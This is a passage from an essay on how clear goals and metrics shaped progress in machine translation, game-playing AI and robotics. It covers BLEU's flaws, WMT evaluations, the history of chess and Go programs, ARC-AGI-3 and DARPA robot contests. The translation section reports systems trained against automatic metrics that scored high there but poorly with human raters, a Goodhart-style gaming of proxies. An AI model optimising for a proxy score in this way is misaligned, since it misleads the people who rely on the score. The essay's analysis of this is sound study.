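| 4 | 7 | 1 | 0.14 |

The fourth root of the product of the precisions is about 0.34. The output has 10 words and the reference 12, so the brevity penalty is e^(−0.2), or about 0.82. The score is 0.82 × 0.34, roughly 0.27, which researchers usually write as 27.

Suppose a second system writes "on Friday the panel reconvenes for a budget vote". This is a better translation, but it shares no three-word sequence with the reference, so its score is 0. Because Papineni and colleagues knew BLEU was unreliable on single sentences, they pooled the counts over a whole test set and preferred several references, hoping such errors would even out. In their trial on Chinese news, the scores of three commercial systems and two human translators correlated at 0.99 with one group of judges' ratings and 0.96 with another's.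 But this was an easy test, because the five entries differed so much in quality.

### Progress under a flawed score

Researchers adopted BLEU almost at once. NIST used it in annual competitions on Arabic and Chinese, run much like its speech tests, and by 2003 Franz Och had published a way to adjust a system's settings directly to raise its BLEU score. Google won the 2005 round with a statistical system and put one online the next year. Neural networks began replacing statistical models around 2014. When Google switched its public service to a neural system in 2016, it reported that human raters comparing the two systems side by side found about 60% fewer errors in the new one's translations on several major language pairs. Because this figure does not depend on BLEU, it matters more than any rise in the score.

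BLEU deserves only part of the credit for this. The statistical approach was already twelve years old when BLEU appeared. After 2001 the American government paid for Arabic and Chinese translation, and the web supplied more parallel text than Brown's group ever had. BLEU probably contributed quick feedback, as the word error rate had in speech recognition.

Meanwhile, the evidence against BLEU grew. Chris Callison-Burch, Miles Osborne and Philipp Koehn pointed out in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006) that one can cut an output between any two neighbouring words that do not appear as a pair in the reference, shuffle the pieces, and never lower the score. The committee sentence above breaks into six pieces, which can be arranged in 6! = 720 orders. One of them, "vote the on the for Friday the committee will meet", also scores 27. They also found that human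 judges in the 2005 Arabic competition ranked first an entry that BLEU ranked only sixth. English speakers had helped to assemble that translation, so it read well but did not resemble the references. BLEU also underrated Systran, which used hand-written rules. It was most misleading when comparing systems that worked in different ways.

*Tangled up in BLEU* (2020), by Nitika Mathur, Timothy Baldwin and Trevor Cohn, showed that a few very bad systems could produce most of the high correlation between a metric and human judgments. Almost any measure can separate a terrible system from a good one, and the correlation could fall sharply when the terrible systems were removed. The paper also found that small gains in BLEU often matched no difference that people could detect. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025)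 found that, on their data, two systems had to be 3 BLEU points apart before one could be 80% confident that people would see a significant difference in the same direction, whereas researchers had commonly treated half a point as meaningful.

The two records are compatible because the improvement from the systems of 2002 to those of 2016 was large enough to show up in a crude score, even if many of the small gains that papers reported in between were noise.

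### The parity claim of 2018

In March 2018 Microsoft announced that its system had matched human translators on a standard test of Chinese–English news. Hany Hassan and colleagues had asked bilingual raters to score sentences one at a time, and found no statistically significant difference between the system and professional translators. Within months, Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk repeated the comparison with professional translators as raters. Asked which version of a single sentence was truer to the Chinese, these raters chose the machine's 50% of the time and the human's 41%, which was not a statistically significant difference. When they judged whole documents instead, they chose the human translation 52% of the time and the machine translation 37%.

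The translations were the same in both conditions. A system that works sentence by sentence may give one company two names in the same article, and a rater who sees one sentence at a time cannot notice. Antonio Toral and colleagues found another flaw in the test. Half of the Chinese sentences were translations from English, which tend to be easier to translate. Microsoft's claim held for the test as stated, but the test was good enough only while systems still made obvious mistakes within sentences.

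### When systems train on the measure

The main competition since 2006 has been WMT, now the Conference on Machine Translation. Its organisers have acted on both criticisms. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) describes a test set of whole documents originally written in the source language. For news, speech and social media, the organisers used a program that predicts from the source text alone how badly systems will translate it, and kept the hardest documents. Annotators marked each stretch of text that contained an error, labelled the error minor or major, and then scored the passage from 0 to 100. Marking the errors first was meant to make the scores more consistent.

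Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the top group in 14 of 16 language pairs, and the professional human translations did so in 6 of the 15 pairs that had them. From English into Chinese, the best system scored 88.4 and the human translation 82.1. From English into Icelandic, which has far less text to learn from, the best system scored 77.6 and the human translation 87.5. All the pairs had much the same kind of test, so some of this contrast probably comes from raw difficulty, although the quality of the human translations also varied.

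A different system, Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT, had come first in all but one language pair in the automatic ranking. That ranking averaged several newer metrics, including neural networks trained on past human ratings and language models used as judges. Tencent had trained its system by reinforcement learning, rewarding translations that scored well on similar metrics. People still rated it highly in many languages, but usually below the leaders. Its worst mismatch was in Egyptian Arabic, where the automatic scores put it first but annotators gave it 3.2 out of 100, against 77.0 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Many systems had written standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, an error that such metrics easily miss. The organisers had warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that the automatic ranking might favour systems that use metrics to choose among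 their own outputs.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, and WMT's data allow an unusually clean check of it. Lavie and colleagues scored each metric by how well it agreed with people about which of two systems was better. BLEU scored 0.770, while COMET22, a neural metric designed to improve on it, scored 0.709. When they removed the systems that had probably been trained or tuned on metrics, COMET22 rose to 0.770 and BLEU barely moved, at 0.769. So BLEU had scored higher at least partly because developers had stopped optimising for it. BLEU's recovery surprised the organisers, who thought harder texts and a wider mix of languages might also have contributed. BLEU still depended heavily on its reference translations, and agreed with people much less where these human translations were poor.

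Across twenty or so systems of mixed quality, the old metrics do about as well as some of their successors, but they fail when the systems are closer in quality and when the text is less ordinary. *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (2026) compared eight models on passages from the Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber* and found almost no correlation between BLEU and the human ranking. Newer metrics can have the same problem. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) tested three metrics that work without a reference on the translations that people had rated best in 2025. The metrics' correlations with the human scores were 0.50, 0.17 and 0.07.

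The same team used those metrics to pick the best of many candidate translations for 3,277 documents, and about 145 of the chosen translations were in the wrong language. Most of these were in fluent Russian or Ukrainian instead of Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. Adding a program that identifies languages removed the problem.

### Replacing a worn measure

WMT (2026) planned to have people judge nearly every system that year and to publish no preliminary automatic ranking. Many language pairs would have no human reference translation. Language models used as judges now agree with people best. *Hy-MT3* (2026), from Tencent's team, reproduces official results in which the leading judges scored about 0.92 at ranking systems, compared with 0.885 for a variant of BLEU and 0.862 for COMET22. The gap was wider on individual passages.

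Developers are now training against these judges, and the old pattern is coming back. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Cohere whose early version translated more than 90% of its training documents without major errors, so the team had to search for harder ones. When the team rewarded the system for high scores from a language-model judge, some qualities improved, but translation into several languages with little data got worse because the judge was weak in them. The average score slipped from 80.1 to 80.0, then reached 81.8 after a short round of corrective training.

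Translation could go through several measures because none of them ever became the definition of success. People kept rating translations every year, and the organisers used those ratings to test the metrics as well as the systems. An automatic metric could therefore be wrong in many ways and still be useful, as long as it captured the large differences between the systems of its time and somebody checked whether it still did. Metrics also need to become more precise as the field succeeds, because better systems differ by less and make subtler mistakes.

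Human ratings now have the same problem. At WMT in 2025, the correlation between annotators was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, where many outputs were in the wrong dialect, but only 0.23 for English–Chinese, where most systems were good. A researcher who rechecked the Serbian results found non-existent words that nobody had marked and correct passages marked as errors. Fiction got the highest scores of any type of text, and the organisers suspected that this was because error-free translations score well under error counting even if they lose the author's voice. Tencent's team had ten annotators rate the same 651 translations, and the scores for a single translation typically varied by about 16 points out of 100, while the top three English–Ukrainian systems at WMT were less than one point apart.

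## Game playing, where the goal is fixed and the difficulty varies

Measuring a chess program's strength requires no human raters, because every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and the score stays exact however strong the players become. The same is true of checkers, backgammon, Go and poker, although poker takes thousands of hands to tell skill from luck. Yet machines mastered these games at very different times, from the early 1990s to 2017.

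### Shannon's procedure

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, explained how a computer could play chess. He chose chess partly because its moves and goal are "sharply defined", and partly because he judged it "neither so simple as to be trivial nor too difficult for satisfactory solution".

He started with perfect play. Chess involves no dice and no hidden cards, and its drawing rules force every game to end. It follows that every position is a forced win for one side or a draw. A machine can find out which by working backwards:

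1. List every legal move, every reply to it, every reply to that, and so on to the end of each possible game.
2. Mark each finished game +1 if White has won, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black has won.
3. Step back one move. If it is White's turn, give the position the highest value that White can reach from it. If it is Black's turn, give it the lowest.
4. Repeat until the values reach the current position, then play the move with the best one.

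This procedure, called minimax, solves chess completely given unlimited computation, which is why it sometimes comes up in arguments about AI alignment. In practice it is useless without shortcuts. Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves a turn, so one move by each side gives roughly 10³ possibilities, and 40 such pairs give 10¹²⁰, the figure that Minsky also used. At a million variations a second, he wrote, the first move would take over 10⁹⁰ years. (He was being generous: the sum comes to about 3 × 10¹⁰⁶.)

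Shannon's main shortcut was to stop after a few moves and estimate who is ahead. He gave a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, took off half a point for each weak pawn, and added a tenth of a point for each legal move. If White has an extra rook and ten more legal moves, while Black has an extra knight and an extra pawn, White leads by 5 + 1 − 3 − 1 = 2. The program then applies minimax to the estimates. In his illustration, White has three moves, and Black's best replies leave White with +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first. The estimates make sense only in quiet positions, because halfway through an exchange of queens one side looks a queen ahead.

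Later programmers saved much of the work with alpha-beta pruning. Once the program has calculated that White's first move guarantees +1, it can reject the second move as soon as it finds the reply that leads to −7, without checking the other replies. At best, this cuts the number of positions to about its square root, so the program can search twice as far ahead in the same time.

Shannon's design became the basis for most early chess programs, according to the survey *Computer Chess and Search*. Chess had an exact goal, an exact test and a written solution by 1950, so a lack of definition cannot explain why another 47 years passed before a machine beat the world champion in a match.

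### Size and the order of the milestones

The usual way to measure a game's size is to raise the number of choices per turn to the power of the number of turns. Chess has about 35 moves per turn over about 80 turns, counting each side's turn separately, so there are roughly 35⁸⁰ ≈ 10¹²³ lines of play. Go has about 250 moves per turn over 150 turns, which gives about 10³⁶⁰. This method counts a position once for every sequence of moves that reaches it, so the number of distinct positions is a useful second measure.

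| Game | Lines of play | Positions | Champion-level play | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 10¹⁴³ | 10²⁰ | about 1993 | TD-Gammon |
| Checkers | 10⁴⁰ | 5 × 10²⁰ | 1994 | Chinook |
| Chess | 10¹²³ | 10⁴³ | 1997 | Deep Blue |
| Go | 10³⁶⁰ | 10¹⁷⁰ | 2016 | AlphaGo |

Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta built the checkers program Chinook on Shannon's plan, with a hand-tuned evaluation and a database of the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left. Chinook won the world title in 1994 when Marion Tinsley withdrew because of illness after six draws. In 2007 the group proved that checkers is a draw with perfect play. The proof had to examine only about 10¹⁴ positions, or one in five million of those possible, so solving the game took far less work than its size implied.

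Backgammon players roll dice, so a program must allow for 21 different rolls with about 20 legal moves each, which makes looking far ahead impractical. Gerald Tesauro of IBM instead trained a neural network, TD-Gammon, to estimate the chance of winning from any position. The program learned by playing against itself. After each move, it adjusted its previous estimate towards the new one, and at the end of the game it adjusted the last estimate towards the result. After 1.5 million games, it lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point over 40 games. The dice probably helped the program learn, because they led it into positions it would not otherwise have reached.

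Deep Blue went back to search, using 480 purpose-built chips to examine about 200 million positions a second. It scored each position with thousands of features that its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters.

Nobody could write a comparable scoring rule for Go, in which all the stones are alike and their value depends on the whole board, so DeepMind built AlphaGo to learn one. DeepMind trained one network to predict the moves of strong human players, improved it through self-play, and trained a second network to estimate who would win. A search used the first network to pick promising moves and the second to evaluate the resulting positions. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016. The next year AlphaZero learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from self-play alone. It beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, while examining about a thousandth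 as many positions per second.

Ranking the four games by number of positions gives the right order, though chance alone would do so one time in 24. Ranking them by number of lines of play does worse, because it puts backgammon after chess. Go on a 9 × 9 board is an exception to the pattern for positions as well. It has about 10³⁸ legal positions, fewer than chess, but programs did not start beating professionals at it until 2007 and 2008. They did so only after Rémi Coulom and others found a substitute for the missing scoring rule. The program finishes the game many times with mostly random moves and counts the wins. The lack of a good way to estimate who was winning seems to have held Go programs back more than the size of the board did.

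Faster computers alone could not have closed the gap between chess and Go. Coding Horror's *Thanks For Ruining Another Game Forever, Computers* lists the price of a billion arithmetic operations a second as $42,000 in 1997 and eight cents in 2015. That is a drop by a factor of about half a million, but Go has more than 10¹²⁰ times as many positions as chess. Cheap processors mattered because they made it possible to train large networks.

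Chess and Go also differed in the effort they received. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that individuals, pairs and university groups had written most Go programs, whereas IBM had put its own engineers and chips into chess. DeepMind later brought a large team and Google's computers to Go, so some of the delay in Go may reflect how few people had been working on it.

### Hidden cards, long games and many players

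Minimax gives every position a value, but in poker that value depends on what the opponent believes. A player who bets only with strong hands wins little because opponents fold, so a good player must also bluff at the right frequency. The solution is a set of probabilities, which minimax over single moves cannot find.

The successful method was counterfactual regret minimisation. A program plays against itself and, after each hand, calculates how much better it would have done with each alternative action. This difference is called regret, and the program then chooses the actions with the most regret more often. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of the program's strategies approaches one that no opponent can beat in the long run.

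Two-player hold'em with fixed bets has only about 10¹⁴ distinct decision points, far fewer than checkers has positions. Hidden information made it hard despite its size, and Alberta's poker program Polaris first won a match against professionals in 2008, 14 years after the same university's Chinook took the checkers title. When players may bet any amount, the count rises to about 10¹⁶¹, but this number overstates the difficulty because a bet of 201 chips is nearly the same as a bet of 200. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's Libratus treated similar bets alike, worked out a rough strategy for the whole game, and recalculated the later stages of each hand during play. It beat four professionals over 120,000 hands in January 2017.

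With more than two players, the method loses its guarantee. Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus still used it, looked only a few moves ahead, and beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019. Computing its basic strategy took eight days on one server, which would have cost about $150 to rent. In bridge, players also have partners, and they exchange coded information through their bids. The French company NukkAI's program beat eight world champions in 2022, in a contest that left out the bidding.

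StarCraft II, a real-time war game, has hidden information and around 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, far more than Go. Yet DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players in 2019, three years after AlphaGo's win. AlphaStar started by imitating recorded human games, so it did not have to discover sensible play among all those actions.

NetHack fits the pattern less well. The player must fetch an amulet from a randomly generated dungeon and escape with it, and anyone can verify success. But a full game takes tens of thousands of turns, and death is permanent. In a 2021 competition, no program came close to winning, and bots with hand-written rules beat the neural networks. Wins were so remote that learning programs almost never reached one, which is the problem McCarthy saw in tests that give no credit for partial success. The organisers instead scored entries by in-game points,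 a proxy that a program can raise without getting much nearer to the amulet.

Diplomacy, a seven-player game of negotiation and betrayal, shows a limit of self-play. Its rules are exact, but doing well depends on what the other players expect. In 2021, Anton Bakhtin and colleagues trained a program from scratch on a version without negotiation. It was superhuman in a two-player variant, but in the seven-player game its habits did not fit those of programs trained on human play. There are several stable ways to play, and a program that has only played against copies of itself may learn one that the other players don't use. Meta's Cicero, which also learned from human games and messages, finished in the top tenth of regular players in an online league in 2022.

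### What forecasters expected

In a lecture in November 1957, printed as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it, but it took forty. They had little evidence for the prediction. In extracts published in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), they remark that several programs knew "the rudiments of chess". A chess-playing contemporary quoted in Chessprogramming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* recalled laughing at the prediction "because I knew too much about chess". In 1968 the Scottish master David Levy bet John McCarthy and others that no program would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won the bet in 1978.

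Predictions about Go, by contrast, were too pessimistic. The astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* in 1997 that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at the game. Coulom, whose program was among the strongest, guessed in 2014 that it would take perhaps ten more years, but it took two.

Simple trend lines did better than either group. By Grace's figures, the best chess programs of 1980 had an Elo rating of about 2,000 and gained about 50 points a year. At that rate, they would have reached Kasparov's rating of about 2,800 in 1996. The rate comes partly from hindsight, but another estimate in her report, 40 points a year since 1960, still gives the year 2000. In Go, the weaker player can start with extra stones as a handicap. The program Crazy Stone beat the veteran professional Yoshio Ishida in 2013 with a four-stone handicap, and programs had been improving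 by about a stone a year, which pointed to wins without a handicap in 2017 or a little later.

The experts' forecasts were right about which game was harder but badly wrong about the dates. Some dates were too early and others too late, so correcting for optimism alone would not have fixed them. All the forecasts concerned problems with perfect tests, so none of the error came from confusion over what would count as success.

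### How fast programs improved, and why

Progress in chess is unusually well documented. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* dates the first published program that could play a full game to 1951 and describes fairly regular improvement since then. Elo ratings convert results into a scale on which a player rated 100 points above an opponent scores about 64% against them. The scale has no ceiling, because programs can play each other once they are too strong for any human to test. Grace later recorded a top rating of 3,558 in July 2020, hundreds of points above any human's.

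Grace estimated in a 2013 report that faster hardware produced about half of the improvement in both chess and Go, but warned that the data are noisy. In chess, for example, an early study found that a program needs about six times the speed to look one level deeper, and that each level is worth about 200 Elo points. If computers double in speed every 18 months, a sixfold gain takes 3.9 years, which works out at 51 points a year. Hardware would then account for all the progress, which Grace thought implausible. The gain per level shrinks above 2,000 points, and on equal hardware one version of Rybka was about 200 points stronger than another from 2006.

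*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compared versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021, a period in which affordable processors became about eight times faster. The extra speed closed 189 rating points of the gap between the versions, which is 30% or 50% of it depending on how one measures the gap. The old version needed about 32 times the computation to match the new one. *Measuring hardware overhang* reports that a modern Stockfish would reach Deep Blue's level on a 1994 personal computer. With modern software, a far smaller machine than Deep Blue could therefore have beaten Kasparov.

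*The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) examines chess, Go and three practical fields, including weather prediction. It attributes between 49% and 94% of the improvement in each to computing power, and finds that steady gains required exponential growth in computation. A fixed goal let programmers keep improving their programs year after year, but the rate of improvement depended heavily on the price of computers.

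Grace also cautions that easily measured qualities may improve faster than vague ones, especially when the measure guides the work. The fields she studied all had good measures, so they cannot show how much slower progress would have been without one.

### What carried over from games

McCarthy, who had helped to make chess a test case for AI, came to think the field had wasted it. Researchers often called chess the fruit fly of AI, after the insect from which biologists learned so much about genetics. McCarthy wrote in 1997 that if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies to race, "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". Deep Blue's chips and chess knowledge were of little use outside chess. On this view, researchers pursued winning because it gave them a clear score, and neglected the question of how humans play well while examining so few positions.

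The complaint applies more to Deep Blue than to its successors. AlphaZero used one method for three games, and DeepMind later adapted it to find faster ways to multiply matrices, find shorter sorting routines, and search for mathematical proofs. The method transfers easily to problems like these, which have exact rules and an automatic score, and which DeepMind turned into games. Only the way of learning transferred, since a network trained on Go still could not play chess or hold a conversation.

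Self-play also has a weakness in Go, because a program that practises against itself learns to beat players like itself, which is only a proxy for playing well against anyone. Tony Wang and colleagues trained an opponent to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a program far stronger than any human, and reported in 2023 that the opponent won more than 97% of its games. It built a shape that KataGo misjudged, and an amateur who learned the method won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked online bot that ran KataGo. Go's rules and results are exact, but millions of practice games had not tested KataGo's play against this shape.

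### Unfamiliar games in 2026

All the programs above had either the rules of one known game or a great deal of practice at it. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark provides neither. An AI system sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, and has to work out the game, including its goal, by experiment. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, says its designers emphasised novelty because developers had begun to train for the earlier ARC tests. The score compares the number of actions a system takes with a baseline from people seeing the game for the first time. A system gets 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as that baseline.

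When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March, every frontier model scored below 1%, The Decoder reported in *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By July the best verified score was 7.78%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Models scored 99% on the public games using the paper's software, which had them write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan.

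In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 99.9% on non-public games. In one run, the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, had expected people to remain more efficient than machines, but this forecast, like earlier ones, failed, after only six months. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra in December. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a smaller system that scored 75.56 on a single graphics processor without internet access.

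The highest scores depend on what a model can remember. ARC Prize tests every company's models with software that passes on only the notes a model saves. With that software, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%. The 100% score came from a setup that preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported the same effect for GPT-5.6 in July.

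Vision was another obstacle. *DiG-bench* (2026) recast five of the games as short strings of text, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level. People were more efficient than AI models on the original games, but not on the text versions. The comparison is rough because some of the spatial puzzles were lost in the conversion. Still, it suggests that the early scores near zero came partly from trouble reading the grid and keeping track of it, and so overstated how hard the rules were to discover.

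Unlike chess, these games are well defined only for the researchers, who had an exact score from the first day. The player had no goal and no rules, much like Reitman's composer at the start of a fugue. The best models can now work out the goal and rules for themselves, at least in small worlds. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* found that Fable 5.2 and two Gemini 4 models were the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a test built around the board game *Earthborne Rangers*. But ARC Prize itself points out that its games are closed and deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect.

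## Robotics and the limits of a clear goal

A robot can close its gripper on the same cup in the same way twice, but hold it the first time and drop it the second, because the handle was wet or the cup stood a millimetre further left. Roboticists often give this unpredictability as the reason robots lag behind chess programs. But robotics has also had some of the most explicit goals in AI, including timed competitions with prize money, so its history can show how much a clear goal helps when the task is physical.

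### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known case for difficulty as a predictor of progress in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that giving them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move around the world was very hard and perhaps impossible. Moravec's paradox is the generalisation that what people find easy is hard for machines, and vice versa. For example, computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but did not match people at marking out objects in photographs until the 2010s (Erdil, 2024, *Moravec's paradox and its implications*).

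Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has given them large, refined and mostly unconscious machinery for it. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People are still bad at it, so it feels hard, but Moravec believed it was not all that difficult in itself. If he was right, people are poor judges of raw difficulty because they cannot notice the work their brains do.

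Narayanan, in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), replies that nobody has tested the paradox and that it rests on a selective list of examples. Plenty of tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, and plenty are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. Researchers rarely discuss either kind, which leaves the tasks on which people and machines differ. *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* makes the same argument and adds that results which match expectations are less memorable. Narayanan also points out that computer vision used to be a standard example of the paradox. It dropped off the list after 2012, when researchers began training neural networks on graphics processors, although most of the ideas dated from the 1980s.

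These criticisms seem right about the paradox as a general law, but the narrower claim that handling objects is hard for machines for physical reasons that engineers can name could still be true. Moravec's examples can't settle this because they differ in how well the task is defined as well as in difficulty. Success at checkers can be measured perfectly, while nobody scores the abilities of a one-year-old. Narayanan suspects that feedback explains much of the pattern, since a program can play millions of chess games and learn the result of each, but can't get quick and accurate verdicts on millions of legal arguments. Contests are useful for examining the narrower claim because they gave physical tasks a score.

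### Contests with a finish line

DARPA's Grand Challenge had a clear goal. A vehicle with no driver and no remote control had to follow a desert route within ten hours, and the fastest to do so won the prize. On 13 March 2004, 15 vehicles set out on a 142-mile course through the Mojave Desert for $1 million. None finished, and the best, Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm, got stuck on an embankment after 7.4 miles. In October 2005, five of 23 vehicles completed a 132-mile course for a prize of $2 million, and all but one went further than Sandstorm had the year before. Stanford's Stanley won in just under seven hours.

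Nineteen months is too short for faster computers to explain much of that improvement. The teams had learned from the first race what to fix, and the race had attracted new teams, including Stanford's. The improvement is probably the best evidence in robotics that a clear goal speeds up work. But DARPA had made the problem easier than ordinary driving. It kept other traffic off the route, and shortly before the start it gave the teams a file of nearly 3,000 GPS points with the width of the corridor and the speed limit for each stretch.

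The Urban Challenge of November 2007 added traffic. Vehicles had six hours to cover about 60 miles of streets on a disused air base. They had to obey California's traffic laws, park, and give way to one another and to cars driven by professionals. Six of the 11 finalists finished, led by Carnegie Mellon's Boss. The streets had no pedestrians or traffic lights.

Google hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams and in 2009 started the project that became Waymo. Five of the six finishers in 2007 used a spinning laser scanner that David Hall had developed after entering the earlier races, and similar scanners became common on driverless cars. Even so, Waymo did not open a driverless service to the general public until October 2020, 13 years after the Urban Challenge, and then only in suburbs of Phoenix.

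After the Fukushima nuclear accident, DARPA set a harder task. At the finals of its Robotics Challenge in June 2015, each robot had an hour to drive a vehicle, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, cross rubble and climb stairs. Three of 23 teams completed all eight tasks, and the winner, the South Korean university KAIST, took 44 minutes. Many robots fell over. Human operators guided the robots over a deliberately poor connection, so the score measured the robot and its operators together. KAIST's robot could kneel and roll on wheels on flat ground, which was good engineering, but its win was therefore weaker evidence of walking ability than a spectator might have assumed. These humanoids did not go on to routine disaster work. DARPA did fund Boston Dynamics' Atlas, which the company replaced in 2024 with an electric model intended for factories.

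Amazon's contest was closer to an actual job. Its first Picking Challenge, in 2015, gave robots 20 minutes to take 12 items from a warehouse shelf. The winning team, from the Technical University of Berlin, picked ten using suction from a vacuum cleaner. About half the teams scored nothing. The 2016 winner, from Delft, picked about 100 items an hour and failed on roughly one in six. People picked about 400 an hour. Amazon ran the contest for the last time in 2017. In May 2025 it introduced Vulcan, a warehouse robot with a sense of touch, and said the robot could handle about three-quarters of the items in its warehouses at speeds comparable to its workers'.

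RoboCup, a football tournament for robots that began in 1997, has the most distant goal, which is for a team of autonomous humanoids to beat the human World Cup champions under official rules by 2050. A target that remote, like the amulet in NetHack, gives designers almost no guidance, so the organisers run easier leagues and tighten the rules as teams improve. RoboCup's biggest commercial offshoot was Kiva Systems, whose non-humanoid robots carry shelves around warehouses. Raffaello D'Andrea, who led Cornell University's champion team of small wheeled robots, co-founded the company. Amazon bought it for $775 million in 2012 and had a million robots in its warehouses by mid-2025.

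Kiva succeeded early because it adapted the building to its robots, which followed markers on the floor in areas closed to people. Car makers had done much the same thing since the 1960s, when they began using robots to weld bodies that always arrived in the same position. Simon's remark that somebody has to prepare a problem for its solver applies almost literally to these places. Where nobody could prepare the surroundings, as on public roads or in homes, useful products came many years after good contest results, if at all, and a lack of goals cannot explain that delay.

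### Slow trials and inexact copies

The difficulty of running many trials explains more of the slow progress in robotics. While learning chess, AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, or roughly 5 million an hour. In 2016 Sergey Levine and colleagues at Google reported that up to 14 robot arms had practised picking up objects for two months, an exceptional effort at the time, and made about 800,000 attempts, or some 550 an hour. Robot arms also wear out and break things, and for many tasks a person has to put the objects back after every attempt.

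Testing is slow for the same reason. Suppose one version of a robot's software succeeds 70% of the time and a new version 80%. A laboratory needs about 290 trials of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. If each trial takes three minutes, including resetting, testing each version takes nearly 15 hours of robot time. A speech researcher could detect a much smaller change within an hour by testing on thousands of recorded words.

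Laboratories also can't easily share a test. The common task method suited speech recognition because recordings can be copied exactly and a recogniser's output doesn't affect what the speaker says next. A robot's actions change what it sees next, so it has to be tested in a live scene, and the lighting, the table and the wear on the gripper will differ between laboratories. Even groups that buy the same set of objects can get results that they cannot compare.

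A sufficiently accurate simulator would solve all of this, and some kinds of robot already have one. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich described Swift, a drone that learned to race mainly in simulation, with some real flight data to correct the simulator's errors. It won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) writes that simulation works well for flying, walking and backflips but is notoriously unreliable for handling objects, because the outcome depends on tiny deformations, changing contacts between surfaces, and friction that varies with microscopic roughness. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

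OpenAI's attempt to solve a Rubik's Cube with one robot hand, published in 2019, shows how much training a robot can need to manipulate an object. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, as it had been able to do for decades. The hand learned to turn them from the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice. The simulator varied the physics at random so that the hand would cope with real conditions. On the hardest scrambles, it succeeded 20% of the time.

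Robotics had agreed goals but often lacked the other two parts of a good definition. Real trials were valid but slow, while simulated trials ran faster but were poor proxies for handling real objects. Simulation was inaccurate because contact and friction are hard to predict, and researchers could not have fixed that by agreeing on a better scoring rule. This makes the effects of poor definition and raw difficulty harder to separate in robotics than in chess. Drone racing suggests that researchers make quick progress once a fast test is also accurate, though flying through gates may simply be easier than using a hand.

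### The data gap

Speech recognition and translation improved when researchers could train on large amounts of existing recordings and text. Robotics had no equivalent. Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. Training a robot requires video paired with the commands that moved its motors, and the largest such collection he knew of held about one year's worth. He wrote that if the rate of collection never rose, a general-purpose robot trained on as much data would be 100,000 years away.

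Goldberg sees a problem with each way of closing the data gap. Human trainers can steer a robot through a task by remote control, but only one attempt at a time. Simulators model physical contact inaccurately. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it of people cooking and folding laundry, but nobody can yet recover finger movements from it precisely enough. He proposes using older engineering methods alongside learning to make robots reliable enough to sell, and collecting data while they work. Ambi Robotics' package-sorting machines gathered 22 years of data in four years this way. Goldberg co-founded Ambi, so he has a stake in this proposal, though Waymo has grown in much the same way.

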